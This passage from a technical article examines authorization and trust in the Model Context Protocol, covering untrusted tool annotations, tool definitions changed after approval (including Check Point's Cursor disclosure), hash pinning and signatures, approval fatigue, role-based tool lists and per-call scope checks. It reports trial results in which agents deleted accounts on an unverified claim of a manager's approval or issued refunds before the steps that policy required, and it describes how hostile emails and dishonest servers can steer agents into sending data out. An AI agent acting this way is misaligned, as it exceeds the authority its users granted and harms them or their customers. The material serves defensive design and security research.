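During the original review of the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. The project compromised by making every annotation only a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*,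 the documentation for one of the project's software kits, has a stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's annotations.

Suppose the converter's operator sets a hint marking the conversion tool as read-only, although the server keeps and resells everything it receives. If the host skips prompts for read-only tools, the user never sees the arguments, and the operator has in effect exempted its own tool from review. Wrongly marking a read-only tool as one that makes changes only causes an unnecessary prompt. A host could therefore reasonably let an untrusted server's hints add prompts, but never remove them.

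Even a true hint from a trusted supplier describes only one tool, so it can't show the danger of combining tools. The mail company could correctly mark read_mail as read-only, yet the agent could still pass what it reads to the converter. The maintainers cite a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In the office agent, read_mail provides the first two and the converter provides the third.

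The rule about untrusted servers also depends on which servers count as trusted, and the maintainers acknowledge that most clients trust any server that has been installed. They give no count, but if they are right, the rule has little effect, because those clients have no untrusted servers to apply it to. The maintainers also wrote that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts, so a user deciding whether to approve a call wouldn't learn that the supplier had marked the tool as destructive.

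### Proposals for more hints

In March 2026, contributors had five proposals open for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. Another proposed a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three proposed one hint each, named unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. Several of the five would help a client detect when a single session met all of Willison's conditions.

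The maintainers suggested judging each proposal partly by whether it described a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some suppliers get it wrong, but a contract is useful only if it is true, so something other than the supplier's claim has to enforce it. A warning icon beside tools marked destructive is a reasonable use of a hint. An assurance that the converter can't pass on what it receives would be a contract. Enforcing it would require controlling the converter's network access or running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted connections. The maintainers would put contracts in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime rather than the annotations.

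By late November, none of the five proposals appeared in the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals. In April the project had set up an interest group to study them. Under its *Tool Annotations Charter*, the group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The group's initial agenda listed the two larger proposals as drafts, along with two other drafts, including one for checking a tool's behaviour just before a call.

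The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, but the Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November doesn't list new risk hints among its priorities. The roadmap's "primitive annotations" item covers labels for the intended audience and priority of content. The older proposals remain valid, but each needs a sponsoring group and a place in the review queue before its next formal review. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer because maintainers have limited time and review the priorities first, as the Model Context Protocol blog explained in August. The maintainers could still add a proposal that the roadmap doesn't list. For now, suppliers have the same four behaviour hints that the project introduced in March 2025.

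### An approval attached to a name

In Invariant's WhatsApp experiment, a server changed a description after approval, which is one form of rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists others. An attacker may redirect a server's address, alter the code behind an unchanged interface or compromise a package the server depends on. Each change may also be too small to raise an alarm on its own.

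The best-documented case of an approval remaining in force after the approved item changed involves installing MCP servers in Cursor, the code editor used in Invariant Labs' experiments. Cursor let a software project include a file listing MCP servers, each with a name, a command to run on the developer's machine and the command's arguments. When a developer opened the project, Cursor asked them to approve any new entry.

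*CVE-2025-54136*, a disclosure by the security company Check Point (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), showed that Cursor attached this approval only to the entry's name. Anyone able to edit a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's machine without asking each time the colleague opened the project. The researchers used this to gain lasting remote access to a test victim's computer.

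Check Point reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the fault, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports a severity score of 7.2. Tenable, another security company, said that nobody had exploited the fault before its disclosure.

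The attacker needed write access to the project and one approval from the victim, which makes this less alarming than a fault that any stranger could use, but developers share projects so that colleagues can change them. Cursor showed the developer a command but tied the approval only to the entry's name. The fix ties the approval to the whole entry. If that entry starts a package without specifying a version, though, the package's publisher can release new code, and the developer's machine may run it without any change to the approved entry.

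### Approved tools that gain new powers

The same mismatch can occur with individual tools. Suppose the mail company adds an optional argument to send_mail for hidden copies. Old calls still work, so a developer checking for compatibility would find nothing wrong. But the user chose "always allow" when every recipient was visible, and the agent can now send copies that the other recipients can't see.

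Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined whether MCP software asks for approval again after a change like this. They built a server that altered a file-reading tool during a session. The new version removed the restriction on which files the tool could read and accepted an outside web address as an argument, but kept the same name and description. They tested four products with this server and assessed four others from source code or documentation, as of 30 September 2026.

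Ameur and colleagues could determine how six products behaved, and none of the six asked for approval again after a tool changed. In the editor VS Code, approvals survived the change because VS Code identifies a tool by its name. Claude Code's documentation likewise describes rules that match names. They couldn't determine how Cursor and Claude Desktop behaved, since both are closed products and their documentation doesn't cover the point. Three of the six products were software kits for building clients, and a developer who uses one could add the missing check. Vercel's kit already had a feature that flags any change, but the developer had to switch it on.

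Such changes are common enough to matter. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public server packages and found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, and 412 of the 580 widened what the tool would accept. Many of the 412 were trivial, but at least 76 affected an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. For example, the Desktop Commander server began letting the caller of its command-running tool choose the command interpreter, so a rule written for the old interpreter might no longer restrict the agent as intended.

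The sample consists of official and popular packages, and a few of them account for most of the serious cases, so these numbers don't represent MCP as a whole. They also include ordinary improvements by honest developers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of registry entries, found a similar pattern among servers. Of those with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody could use its data to detect a changed tool.

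### Notifications, hashes and signatures

MCP's notification that a tool list has changed helps only when the supplier is honest. The specification recommends the notification but doesn't require it, so a supplier who wants to conceal a change can choose not to send it. The notification also doesn't describe the change, so the client must fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to see what changed.

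A client can detect changes without the supplier's cooperation by pinning the definition. When the user approves a tool, the client computes and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if even one character of the definition does. It computes the hash again whenever the server resends the definition. If the new hash differs from the stored one, the client can suspend the tool and ask the user. This check would have caught the change in the WhatsApp experiment.

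The hash has to cover everything that matters, including the schema, the hints and the display title. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a schema. Its developers later removed the feature. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends also pinning the server's address and, for packaged servers, a hash of the package.

Signatures can help show who wrote the first version of a tool definition, which pinning can't do. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which a supplier signs each tool definition with a private key. The client uses the matching public key to confirm that the private key's holder signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. The signed definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, such as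 OAuth scopes.

The client then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. A new version requires new approval. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again. If the server sends an older version, the client can allow it, warn the user or block it. This check matters because an attacker might bring back an old definition with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid.

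Bhatt and colleagues also let the definition include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests that the software behind the tool accepts. If the mail company changed that contract but not the wording of send_mail, the hash would change and the client would ask for approval.

They published a demonstration, but acknowledge that suppliers and clients would both have to adopt the extension and that suppliers would have to keep their keys secure. A stolen key would let an attacker sign a harmful definition as the supplier. A dishonest supplier could sign a harmful version with its own key, and the only remaining safeguard would be that the user has to approve the new version.

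### Different behaviour behind the same text

All of these methods check text that the supplier provides or software that the supplier distributes. None establishes what a remote server does with a request:

| Method | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change notification | The server has announced a different list | The supplier leaves out the announcement |
| Pinned definition | The text matches what the user approved | The server's code changes, or the text was dishonest from the start |
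| Signed definition | The holder of a particular key issued the text | The supplier is dishonest, or someone has stolen the key |
| API contract hash | The declared interface is the same | The server handles the same requests differently |
| Pinned package | A local server uses the same package | The package was harmful already, or it relies on an outside service that changes |

Suppose the converter's operator starts saving every request but doesn't change the tool's name, description or schema. The pinned hash still matches and the signature remains valid. The client has nothing else to compare, because the code runs on the operator's machine. When Ameur and colleagues made this kind of change in a test, it got past all six rules they tried, including full pinning.

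The main example in *ETDI* has the same difficulty. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and its supplier later alters the server's code so that it also uploads financial documents, while keeping the version number at 1.0. Bhatt and colleagues present their design as a remedy for such attacks. But the supplier could leave the signed definition untouched and reuse the old API contract hash, which the supplier itself provides, so the client would see no difference. If the wallpaper tool had no access to the documents, the new code could not upload them.

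A tool that was malicious from the start defeats these checks without changing, because the user approves its first definition and the client preserves it. If the supplier later removed a hostile passage from the description, a pinning client would warn the user about that change.

### Whether people read the prompts

Pinning and signing both end in a question to the user, so their value depends on how carefully the user answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who are asked too many questions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

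Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some dialogs. But a person can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure attention in the same way.

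Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

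Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk, and people may be more careful on their own machines. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. An extra argument in a tool's schema would probably be harder to notice.

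Stricter pinning therefore leads to more approval requests. Across the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, pinning whole definitions would have produced 2,004 requests to approve an existing tool again, 807 of them for only a new description or title. Their rule requires approval only when the new schema might allow something the old one didn't, or when the software can't determine whether it does. It would have produced 645 requests, and it caught all 412 changes that widened a schema while leaving old calls valid.

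This rule reduces requests partly by ignoring descriptions, so it would silently accept a description that had become poisoned. To avoid that, a host could group all the changes in a release into one prompt that shows the old and new text side by side. The 2,004 requests came from 565 pairs of successive releases, so grouping would have left at most 565 prompts. A company could also suspend changed tools until an administrator has reviewed them, so that employees wouldn't have to decide in the middle of a task.

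## Should an agent be shown only the tools it may call?

Showing the model only the tools it may call is one way to reduce the number of calls agents propose that somebody has to refuse, so users would face fewer prompts. There are good reasons for and against doing this, and MCP leaves the choice to servers. Either way, the server still has to refuse forbidden calls, as the Kubernetes fault CVE-2026-46519 showed.

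### Reasons to hide forbidden tools

Besides causing pointless refusals, listing forbidden tools makes the list longer, and a long list makes mistakes more likely. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available. The definitions from five common workplace servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. (These tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads, and have nothing to do with access tokens.)

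A tool list can also reveal too much. A company's internal server might offer tools called freeze_payroll and export_customer_records, with descriptions that name the systems behind them. An employee whose agent can't use either tool doesn't need to see them, and anything in a model's context may end up in its replies. Hiding the definitions doesn't help if the information is already public, as the Kubernetes server's tool names were. Callers can also learn which hidden tools exist if the server returns different errors for forbidden and nonexistent tools.

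The software company Progress documents an MCP server that uses the same settings for listing and calling tools, which makes it harder for the two to become inconsistent. Developers assign scopes to each tool, and the server hides the tool from any client that lacks them. If such a client calls the tool anyway, the server refuses and returns instructions for obtaining the required scopes. But only clients that call a hidden tool receive these instructions, and they are the clients least likely to need them.

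### A trial of role-based lists

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Stettler, Girardet and colleagues tested a design that links the tools an agent sees more closely to the tools it may call. They work for Skilder, which makes the system.

An agent using Skilder starts with four general-purpose tools and a catalogue of roles, such as Tier 1 Support and Billing Admin. When the agent "learns" a role, it receives that role's instructions and tools. It must then make every call through Skilder, which refuses any tool outside the roles the agent has learned. The model decides when to learn a role, so within the catalogue, discovering a tool brings permission to use it. This is safer than treating a supplier's list as permission, because the session's settings determine in advance which roles the agent can learn. A hostile email could still lead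 the agent to learn an unnecessary role from its catalogue.

The researchers compared Skilder with two other arrangements. In one, the model saw a flat list of all the tools. In the other, a coordinating agent passed work to specialist agents, each with its own short list of tools. They used 13 customer-service scenarios, 15 basic tools and six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and several cheaper models. Each model attempted ten of the scenarios ten times each and the other three scenarios five times each.

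In one scenario, someone who had been getting ordinary support claimed that a manager had approved deleting some user accounts. Agents with the flat list made a destructive call in 23 of 60 trials. Agents in the specialist arrangement did so in three, although the coordinator could still reach the specialist that had the deletion tools. Agents made no destructive calls when the researchers removed that specialist or when they used Skilder. Shorter lists probably contributed to the fall from 23 to three, but the specialists also had their own instructions and often refused the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter lists.

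Another scenario separates the effect of a shorter list from that of enforcement more clearly. A customer wants a refund after an outage, but company policy requires the agent to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a credit before it refunds anything. Support agents may issue refunds, so the refund tool was available in every arrangement. The researchers tested the flat list and Skilder's support role, each with and without a guard that blocked refunds until the earlier steps were complete:

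| Tools available to the model | Guard | Refunds issued too early | Task completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | No | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Support role | No | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All tools | Yes | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Support role | Yes | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The guard prevented every early refund, whichever list the model had. Without the guard, there were nine early refunds with the longer list and five with the shorter one, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The specialist agents, which also had short lists, issued 18 early refunds. These results support enforcement much more strongly than filtering. However, the guard enforced the order of steps for a tool that every agent was allowed to use, so this scenario doesn't show how often agents call forbidden tools they can see.

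A list of tools can't express some rules, such as a limit on the size of a refund. In a third scenario, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent that could approve no more than $500. With the flat list, which had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. Skilder allowed no refund above $500, but only one agent tried to issue one, so the trials barely tested the limit. In nine trials, agents issued a $500 refund, which the limit permitted, although the customer hadn't agreed to accept it.

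Role-based lists also made ordinary work harder for some models. Across four routine scenarios, agents succeeded in 198 of 240 trials with Skilder and 229 of 240 with the flat list. Most of the gap came from Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to complete the steps for learning a role. Claude Opus 4.7 failed three trials because it treated the role's instructions as a prompt injection and described Skilder's internal steps to the customer. The instructions arrive as a tool result, so a model trained to distrust instructions in tool results may also distrust its operator's real policy.

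Context savings depended on the number of tools. With 30 tools, a simple customer lookup used about the same number of tokens with Skilder as with the flat list. With 225 tools, it used 9,084 tokens with Skilder and 51,330 with the flat list. The lookup was slower with Skilder, taking roughly 9 to 12 seconds instead of 3 to 6, because the agent had to learn a role first. Stettler and colleagues ran each size once, with one model and without prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of repeated text. Caching would make a long, unchanging list cheaper than one would expect from the token counts.

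No forbidden call ran during the Skilder trials, but the researchers tested a simulation of Skilder's rules with made-up data, and they reran three scenarios after revising the set-up or scoring. The result supports the design of the rules, but a real product could still let calls bypass them, as Obot's gateway did.

### Searching for tools on demand

Anthropic's tool search also shortens the list of tools the model sees, but it doesn't control permission. The developer supplies all the definitions and marks most of them for later loading. At first, the model sees only a search tool and any tools the developer left unmarked. When it needs another tool, it searches for one, and Anthropic's service adds the full definitions of the three to five most relevant tools to the context. The model can then call those tools. Anthropic reports that this typically reduces the space definitions take up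 by more than 85%, which would bring 55,000 tokens down to about 8,000.

If the office agent searched for a way to email the hotel invoice, the results would probably include send_mail even if the user had allowed only reading. The search selects tools by relevance, so another component has to block the call. The search could also miss read_mail, which would hide a tool the agent is allowed to use.

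The search covers the names and descriptions that suppliers write for tools and arguments, so a supplier might word a description to make its tool appear in more searches. But a poisoned description can't affect the model unless a search brings it into the context, which protects agents that never need that kind of tool.

The search adds a step and some delay. Anthropic recommends it for agents with at least ten tools or more than 10,000 tokens of definitions, so the office agent, with only three tools, would gain little. According to Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for agent developers, the feature is on by default with some exceptions. Someone who checks the definitions in the context of an agent that uses it may therefore see only a small fraction of the tools the agent can call.

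### Reasons to list forbidden tools

An agent can't request permission for a tool it doesn't know about. Suppose the user has allowed the office agent only to read mail, then asks it to forward the hotel invoice to the accountant. If send_mail is listed, the model can propose the call, and the host can refuse it and then ask the user for permission to send mail. If the tool is hidden, the model will probably tell the user that it can't send mail, although the user could have allowed it in a few seconds.

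Hiding tools can also make planning harder. One scenario in the Skilder trial required the agent to realize from a single request that it needed both a billing role and a support role. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs with the flat list but only seven with Skilder, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from ten to nine. But Gemma 4 rose from zero to ten, so some models plan better when they have to choose roles first.

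A server could take both sets of arguments into account by hiding tools the caller could never get permission to use and listing those the user could still allow. For example, the mail company might hide its staff's account-deletion tool from all customers but show send_mail to users who haven't yet allowed sending. The description of send_mail could mention that it needs further permission, since MCP has no field for this.

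### How long a list stays valid

A correctly filtered list can become wrong when the user's permissions change. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines two caching instructions that MCP servers have had to attach to every tool list since July 2026. The ttlMs field is how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the list as fresh. The cacheScope field is "public" if a stored copy may go to any user and "private" if only requests with the same authorization may reuse it.

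Suppose the mail server now filters its list by permission. It marks the list private and gives it a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes:

| Time | Event | Tools in the client's stored list |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The client fetches the list while the user allows reading and sending | read_mail and send_mail |
| 9:02 | The user withdraws permission to send | read_mail and send_mail |
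| 9:03 | The model proposes a send_mail call | read_mail and send_mail |
| 9:05 | The list expires, but the client doesn't need it yet | read_mail and send_mail |
| 9:20 | A new task begins, and the client fetches the list again | read_mail |

At 9:03, the list is wrong but still fresh under the protocol. A server that checks the user's current permission will refuse the call. If the server doesn't check and the host treats the stored list as permission, the email will go out a minute after the user tried to prevent it.

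The server could shorten this gap by notifying the client of the change at 9:02, which would make the stored list stale immediately. The gap could also last longer than five minutes, because a client may keep using a stale list if it can't fetch a new one. A server can also send a long list in several pages with separate lifetimes, so the client may combine pages from different times into a list that the server never offered.

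New permissions can reach the agent sooner than withdrawn ones. If the user allows the agent to send mail and the host receives a new access token, the client can't reuse a private tool list fetched with the old token and has to fetch a new one. If the user withdraws permission in the mail company's settings and the token stays the same, the client may keep using the old list until it expires.

The public setting can cause a different error when several people share a gateway. Suppose Maria is allowed to send mail but Tom is only allowed to read it, and the mail company mistakenly marks its filtered lists as public. If Maria's client fetches her list and Tom's client requests his a minute later, the gateway may return Maria's copy, so Tom's agent sees send_mail. If Tom's client had made the first request, Maria's agent might not have seen send_mail for up to five minutes. As long as the server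 checks each call, Tom still can't send mail, but he can learn about tools that the company meant to hide from him.

The caching page of the Model Context Protocol specification warns that a public list may be shared between users with different access tokens, even if the server requires them to sign in. It therefore requires servers to apply "appropriate per-primitive access controls" and forbids them to rely on cacheScope alone. Because primitives include tools, this page requires permission checks on individual tools more directly than the *Tools* page does, though "appropriate" is as hard to test as the *Tools* page's "proper".

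McCaffrey (2026) explains in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind these rules, that servers must state a cacheScope because no default would be safe for older servers. But a code comment in the same proposal gives "public" as the default. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* for Python and *Caching* for PHP describe a safer default in the project's own software kits, "private" with a lifetime of zero, which prevents any reuse until a developer changes the default.

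Filtering also makes caching less useful. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) describes agents that start many helper agents, each of which previously had to fetch every server's tool list again. With 20 helpers and five servers, that meant 100 requests. If the helpers can reuse the first agent's lists, only five requests are needed. But if each helper has its own access token, limited to the permissions it needs, the helpers can't share private lists and the number returns to 100. A server that lists every tool for everyone can avoid this by marking its list public.

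### References that carry permission

Researchers who favour capability-based security argue that a program should be able to name a resource only if it has the authority to use it, so they would object to separating a tool's name from the permission to use it.

In the compiler incident, the customer supplied the billing file's name, but the authority to overwrite it came from the operators. Hardy proposed that the operators give the compiler a capability for its statistics file and that each customer give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each capability for its intended purpose, without handling any file names. A customer with no access to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it, and so couldn't trick the compiler into overwriting it.

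Hardy, whose company made a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, also argued that such systems were simpler. At Tymshare, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's later systems were usually smaller than equivalents that used access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

An access list records, for each resource, who may use it. Giving each user a set of capabilities records the same facts, but Miller and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ in how a program refers to a resource. With access lists, the program supplies a name, such as a file name, and the system looks up the permission separately. A capability provides the reference and the permission together. They call this property "no designation without authority" and maintain that no access-list system can have it.

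They also reject the claim that nobody can withdraw access once a program holds a capability. The owner can give the program a reference to an intermediary that forwards its requests, then turn off the forwarding. In the mail example, the agent would lose access at 9:02 even if its stored list stayed out of date until 9:20.

*Security Like It's 1977*, from Semgrep, which sells security software, applies the same argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "You can't name something you can't touch." MCP tool names don't work this way, because anyone can write "send_mail" and the authority to use the tool comes separately, in an access token. Miller and colleagues warn that combining names and authority from separate sources is likely to produce confused deputies.

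In a capability system, an agent without a reference to the mail-sending function cannot make the request, whereas filtering an MCP tool list only hides the function's name from the model.

### "A name, not a capability"

MCP's advice on state handles deals with the same distinction. A state handle identifies something a server has created, such as a shopping basket or a database connection. The server returns the handle to the model, which copies it into later calls.

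Since July 2026, handles have also replaced changes to the tool list as a way to make one call depend on another. Previously, a database server might list its query tool only after the agent had called connect_database. Under Alexander's proposal, now part of the protocol, the server lists the query tool from the start and requires a connection handle as an argument. A call without a valid handle returns an error with an instruction to connect first.

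The Model Context Protocol specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", meaning that having a handle shouldn't be enough to use what it identifies. A handle can look like a capability because it points to one particular thing and may be impossible to guess. But handles appear in chat logs and in the instructions agents give their helpers, where other people may see them, so the server should still check each call. Alexander compares this to Google Docs, where a document's identifier appears in web addresses and browser histories, but the document's sharing settings determine who can open it.

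A server without authentication can't make this check, so anyone who has the handle can use it, just as anyone with a share link can open the document. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that a carelessly designed handle could become "a magic token with unlimited power".

### Where the two approaches disagree

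Under both MCP's advice and the capability tradition, knowing a name should never be enough to gain access. The MCP project advises server developers to check permission separately because names and handles are ordinary text. Capability designers make references unforgeable, so a program can obtain one only by legitimate means. Neither approach supports treating a tool as permitted just because a supplier has listed it.

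They disagree about whether checking the caller's identity is enough. Suppose a user has a personal basket and a company basket at the same shop, and a hostile email includes the company basket's handle. If the agent uses that handle to add an item, the server will accept the call because the user has access to the basket. The check blocks people who lack access, but it doesn't establish that the user chose this basket. In a capability system that keeps references separate from ordinary data, the email couldn't have supplied a working reference.

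MCP can't easily adopt this protection because language models receive and produce text. A capability written into a model's context would become a password that could leak into a log or be copied from an email. A host could avoid this by keeping the real references outside the model and giving the model short labels for them. Unix does something similar with file descriptors, the small numbers a running program uses to refer to its open files. Each number has meaning only for that program. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

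For the office agent, the host could keep a table of only the tools and baskets the user had chosen for the current task. The model could write any label, but the host would resolve only labels in the table. The agent would then see only what it may use, and the host could safely enforce that list because it had built it from the user's permissions.

The model could still choose the wrong entry from the table. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack. They stop attacks that require the attacker to explicitly name a resource, but an attacker may also influence the deputy's choice among its own references. For instance, an agent with one reference for emailing the accountant and another for emailing all customers might send the invoice to the customers after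 reading a hostile message.

Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack, but these conditions are so strict that they make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also proved that a system can prevent the attacks with fewer restrictions by tracking which values an attacker has influenced. Such tracking is much harder for an AI agent, because any text in the model's context may influence any call the model proposes.

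## How can permission be checked separately for each call?

Tracking every influence on a model's choice may be impractical, but a system can check each call before running it. Suppose the user has allowed the office agent only to read mail, then asks it to forward the Lisbon hotel invoice to the accountant. The mail server lists send_mail, so the model proposes calling it with the accountant's address and the invoice.

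The call goes to an enforcement point, which identifies the user and the agent from the access token and takes the tool's name and arguments from the request. It sends these details to a policy service, a separate program that holds the rules. Depending on the answer, the enforcement point lets the call through, refuses it, or tells the client to ask the user for more permission. It doesn't use the tool list.

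### A decision with four inputs

Access-control engineers often describe this decision as a function:

decision = f(subject, action, resource, context)

AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for sending these four inputs to a policy service, which answers permit or deny. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a way to use it with MCP. The invoice email might produce this query:

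| Input | Meaning | Value for the invoice email | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person whose authority the call would use | The user | Access token |
| Action | What the call would do | send_mail | Tool name in the request |
| Resource | What the call would act on | The accountant's address | Argument written by the model |
| Context | Other relevant circumstances | The office agent's identity | Access token |

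If the company lets this user's agents write to colleagues and the accountant, the service returns "permit". It would return "deny" if the same email were going to the currency converter's operator.

A filtered tool list can't make that distinction. When the server builds the list, it can tell who is asking and which tools exist, but the model hasn't chosen a recipient yet.

OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes two queries. One finds all the tools a user may call, so the server can list them. The other checks whether the user may call a specific tool at that moment. Both use the same stored grants, so their results are less likely to conflict. In one example, a user receives permission to call a tool for an hour from 10:00. A check at 10:30 succeeds and one at 11:30 fails, even if the agent still has a list that includes the tool.

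OpenFGA also gives an example of a rule that applies inside a tool. Two employees may call get_documents, but only the one who is an administrator receives private documents. A rule based only on the tool's name would have to either give both employees the private documents or block one of them from using the tool at all.

Permission rules can be more precise when they use more inputs, but only if the values are reliable. Surapani and colleagues point out that a role such as "support assistant" is too coarse for deciding on individual calls, because the right decision may depend on the customer and the state of the ticket. Rules based on many attributes can take these details into account. But if the enforcement point gets an attribute such as the task's purpose from the model, its decision depends on information from the component it is supposed to control.

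### Scopes for individual tools

A server can use OAuth scopes alone to let an agent list tools without letting it call them. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes such a design for the company's own product. An agent needs one scope to connect and another to list the tools. To call a tool, it also needs a general scope for calls and any scopes that the particular tool requires.

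In the invoice example, the agent's token has a scope for reading mail but none for sending it. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, the mail server should answer the send_mail call with a 403 error marked "insufficient_scope" and name the scopes the call needs. The client then requests a new token that covers its earlier scopes and the missing one. If the user agrees on a consent page, the client repeats the call. The protocol's term for this process is step-up authorization.

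The server should name all the missing scopes together, because otherwise one email could lead to several consent pages. The client should try only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent. If an agent is working on its own behalf, with no user to ask, its client may give up immediately.

The scopes a call requires can depend on its arguments. In *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, pcarleton gives the example of a tool on GitHub's MCP server that may need an extra scope for a private repository but not for a public one. The mail company could use one scope for writing to colleagues and another for writing to outsiders. But it couldn't practically create a scope for every address, so the consent page would still describe a broad permission even if the user wanted to send only one invoice.

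Clients keep their earlier scopes because otherwise the new token would let the agent send mail but might stop it from reading mail. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this rule with long tasks in which an agent discovers partway through that it needs more access. The drawback is that the agent's permissions grow over time. After forwarding the invoice, it can still send mail in later tasks until the permission expires or somebody withdraws it.

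WorkOS, which sells login and authorization software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier. MCP's step-up process deals only with missing scopes, so the deletion goes ahead. WorkOS argues that the protocol has no standard way for a server to require the user to confirm their presence.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets a server ask the user for input. The client collects the answer and resends the call with the answer included. A server that trusts the client could use this to ask the user for confirmation. But the answer comes through the client, so it doesn't prove that a person saw the question.

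### Whether the tool list should state scopes

Under the current rules, a client might not learn which scope a tool needs until the server refuses a call. The GitHub discussion *Can tools/list surface scope requirements to reduce runtime 403s?* considers a server with 150 tools, only 40 of which the user has permission to call. If the server lists all 150, the model has to choose from a list that includes 110 tools it can't use, and refusals become routine.

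One possible change raised in the discussion is for the server to state each tool's required scopes in the tool list. Another is to list only the tools that the user may call. The only respondent favours stating typical requirements as hints and making the final decision when the call arrives. The respondent advises against filtering lists by user as the default, because clients would lose information that helps them plan and operators would find problems harder to diagnose.

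It seems sensible to treat the stated scopes as hints, since the supplier would provide them along with the rest of the definition. If the mail company left out the sending scope, a server that checked calls would still refuse the email. A client that requested every stated scope in advance might lead the user to grant more than the task needed if the company had listed too many.

Some developers already declare a tool's authorization requirements in a field called securitySchemes, as OpenAI's documentation instructs. In *Are ChatGPT docs lying about this MCP tool field existing?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes that documentation and asks whether MCP has the field. It doesn't, so another host may ignore scopes declared there for ChatGPT.

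The MCP project formed a Tool Scopes Working Group to address these questions, with facilitators from OpenAI, GitHub, Asana and three other companies. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting*, a page from February 2026, notes that the specification explains how a server can request more scopes but not how to define or manage scopes for individual tools, so developers have to build this part themselves.

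GitHub checked permission for each call by putting extra software in front of the standard MCP software development kit. Each message has to be parsed twice, and some scopes can't be matched to a tool without looking at the call's arguments.

A server that streams its answer has to check permission before the stream starts, because it may send the status code before the tool's code runs. If a scope then turns out to be missing, the server can no longer change the status to 403.

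*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes adding such a check to one of the project's software kits. A developer would declare the scopes for each tool, and the kit would compare them with the token's scopes before running the tool. The proposal was still open in May.

A separate draft by SamMorrowDrums, a facilitator of the working group, would let a client request a tool's updated definition just before calling it. The server would return the whole definition, so a later version could add scopes, costs or usage limits without creating another kind of request. The draft doesn't include scopes yet.

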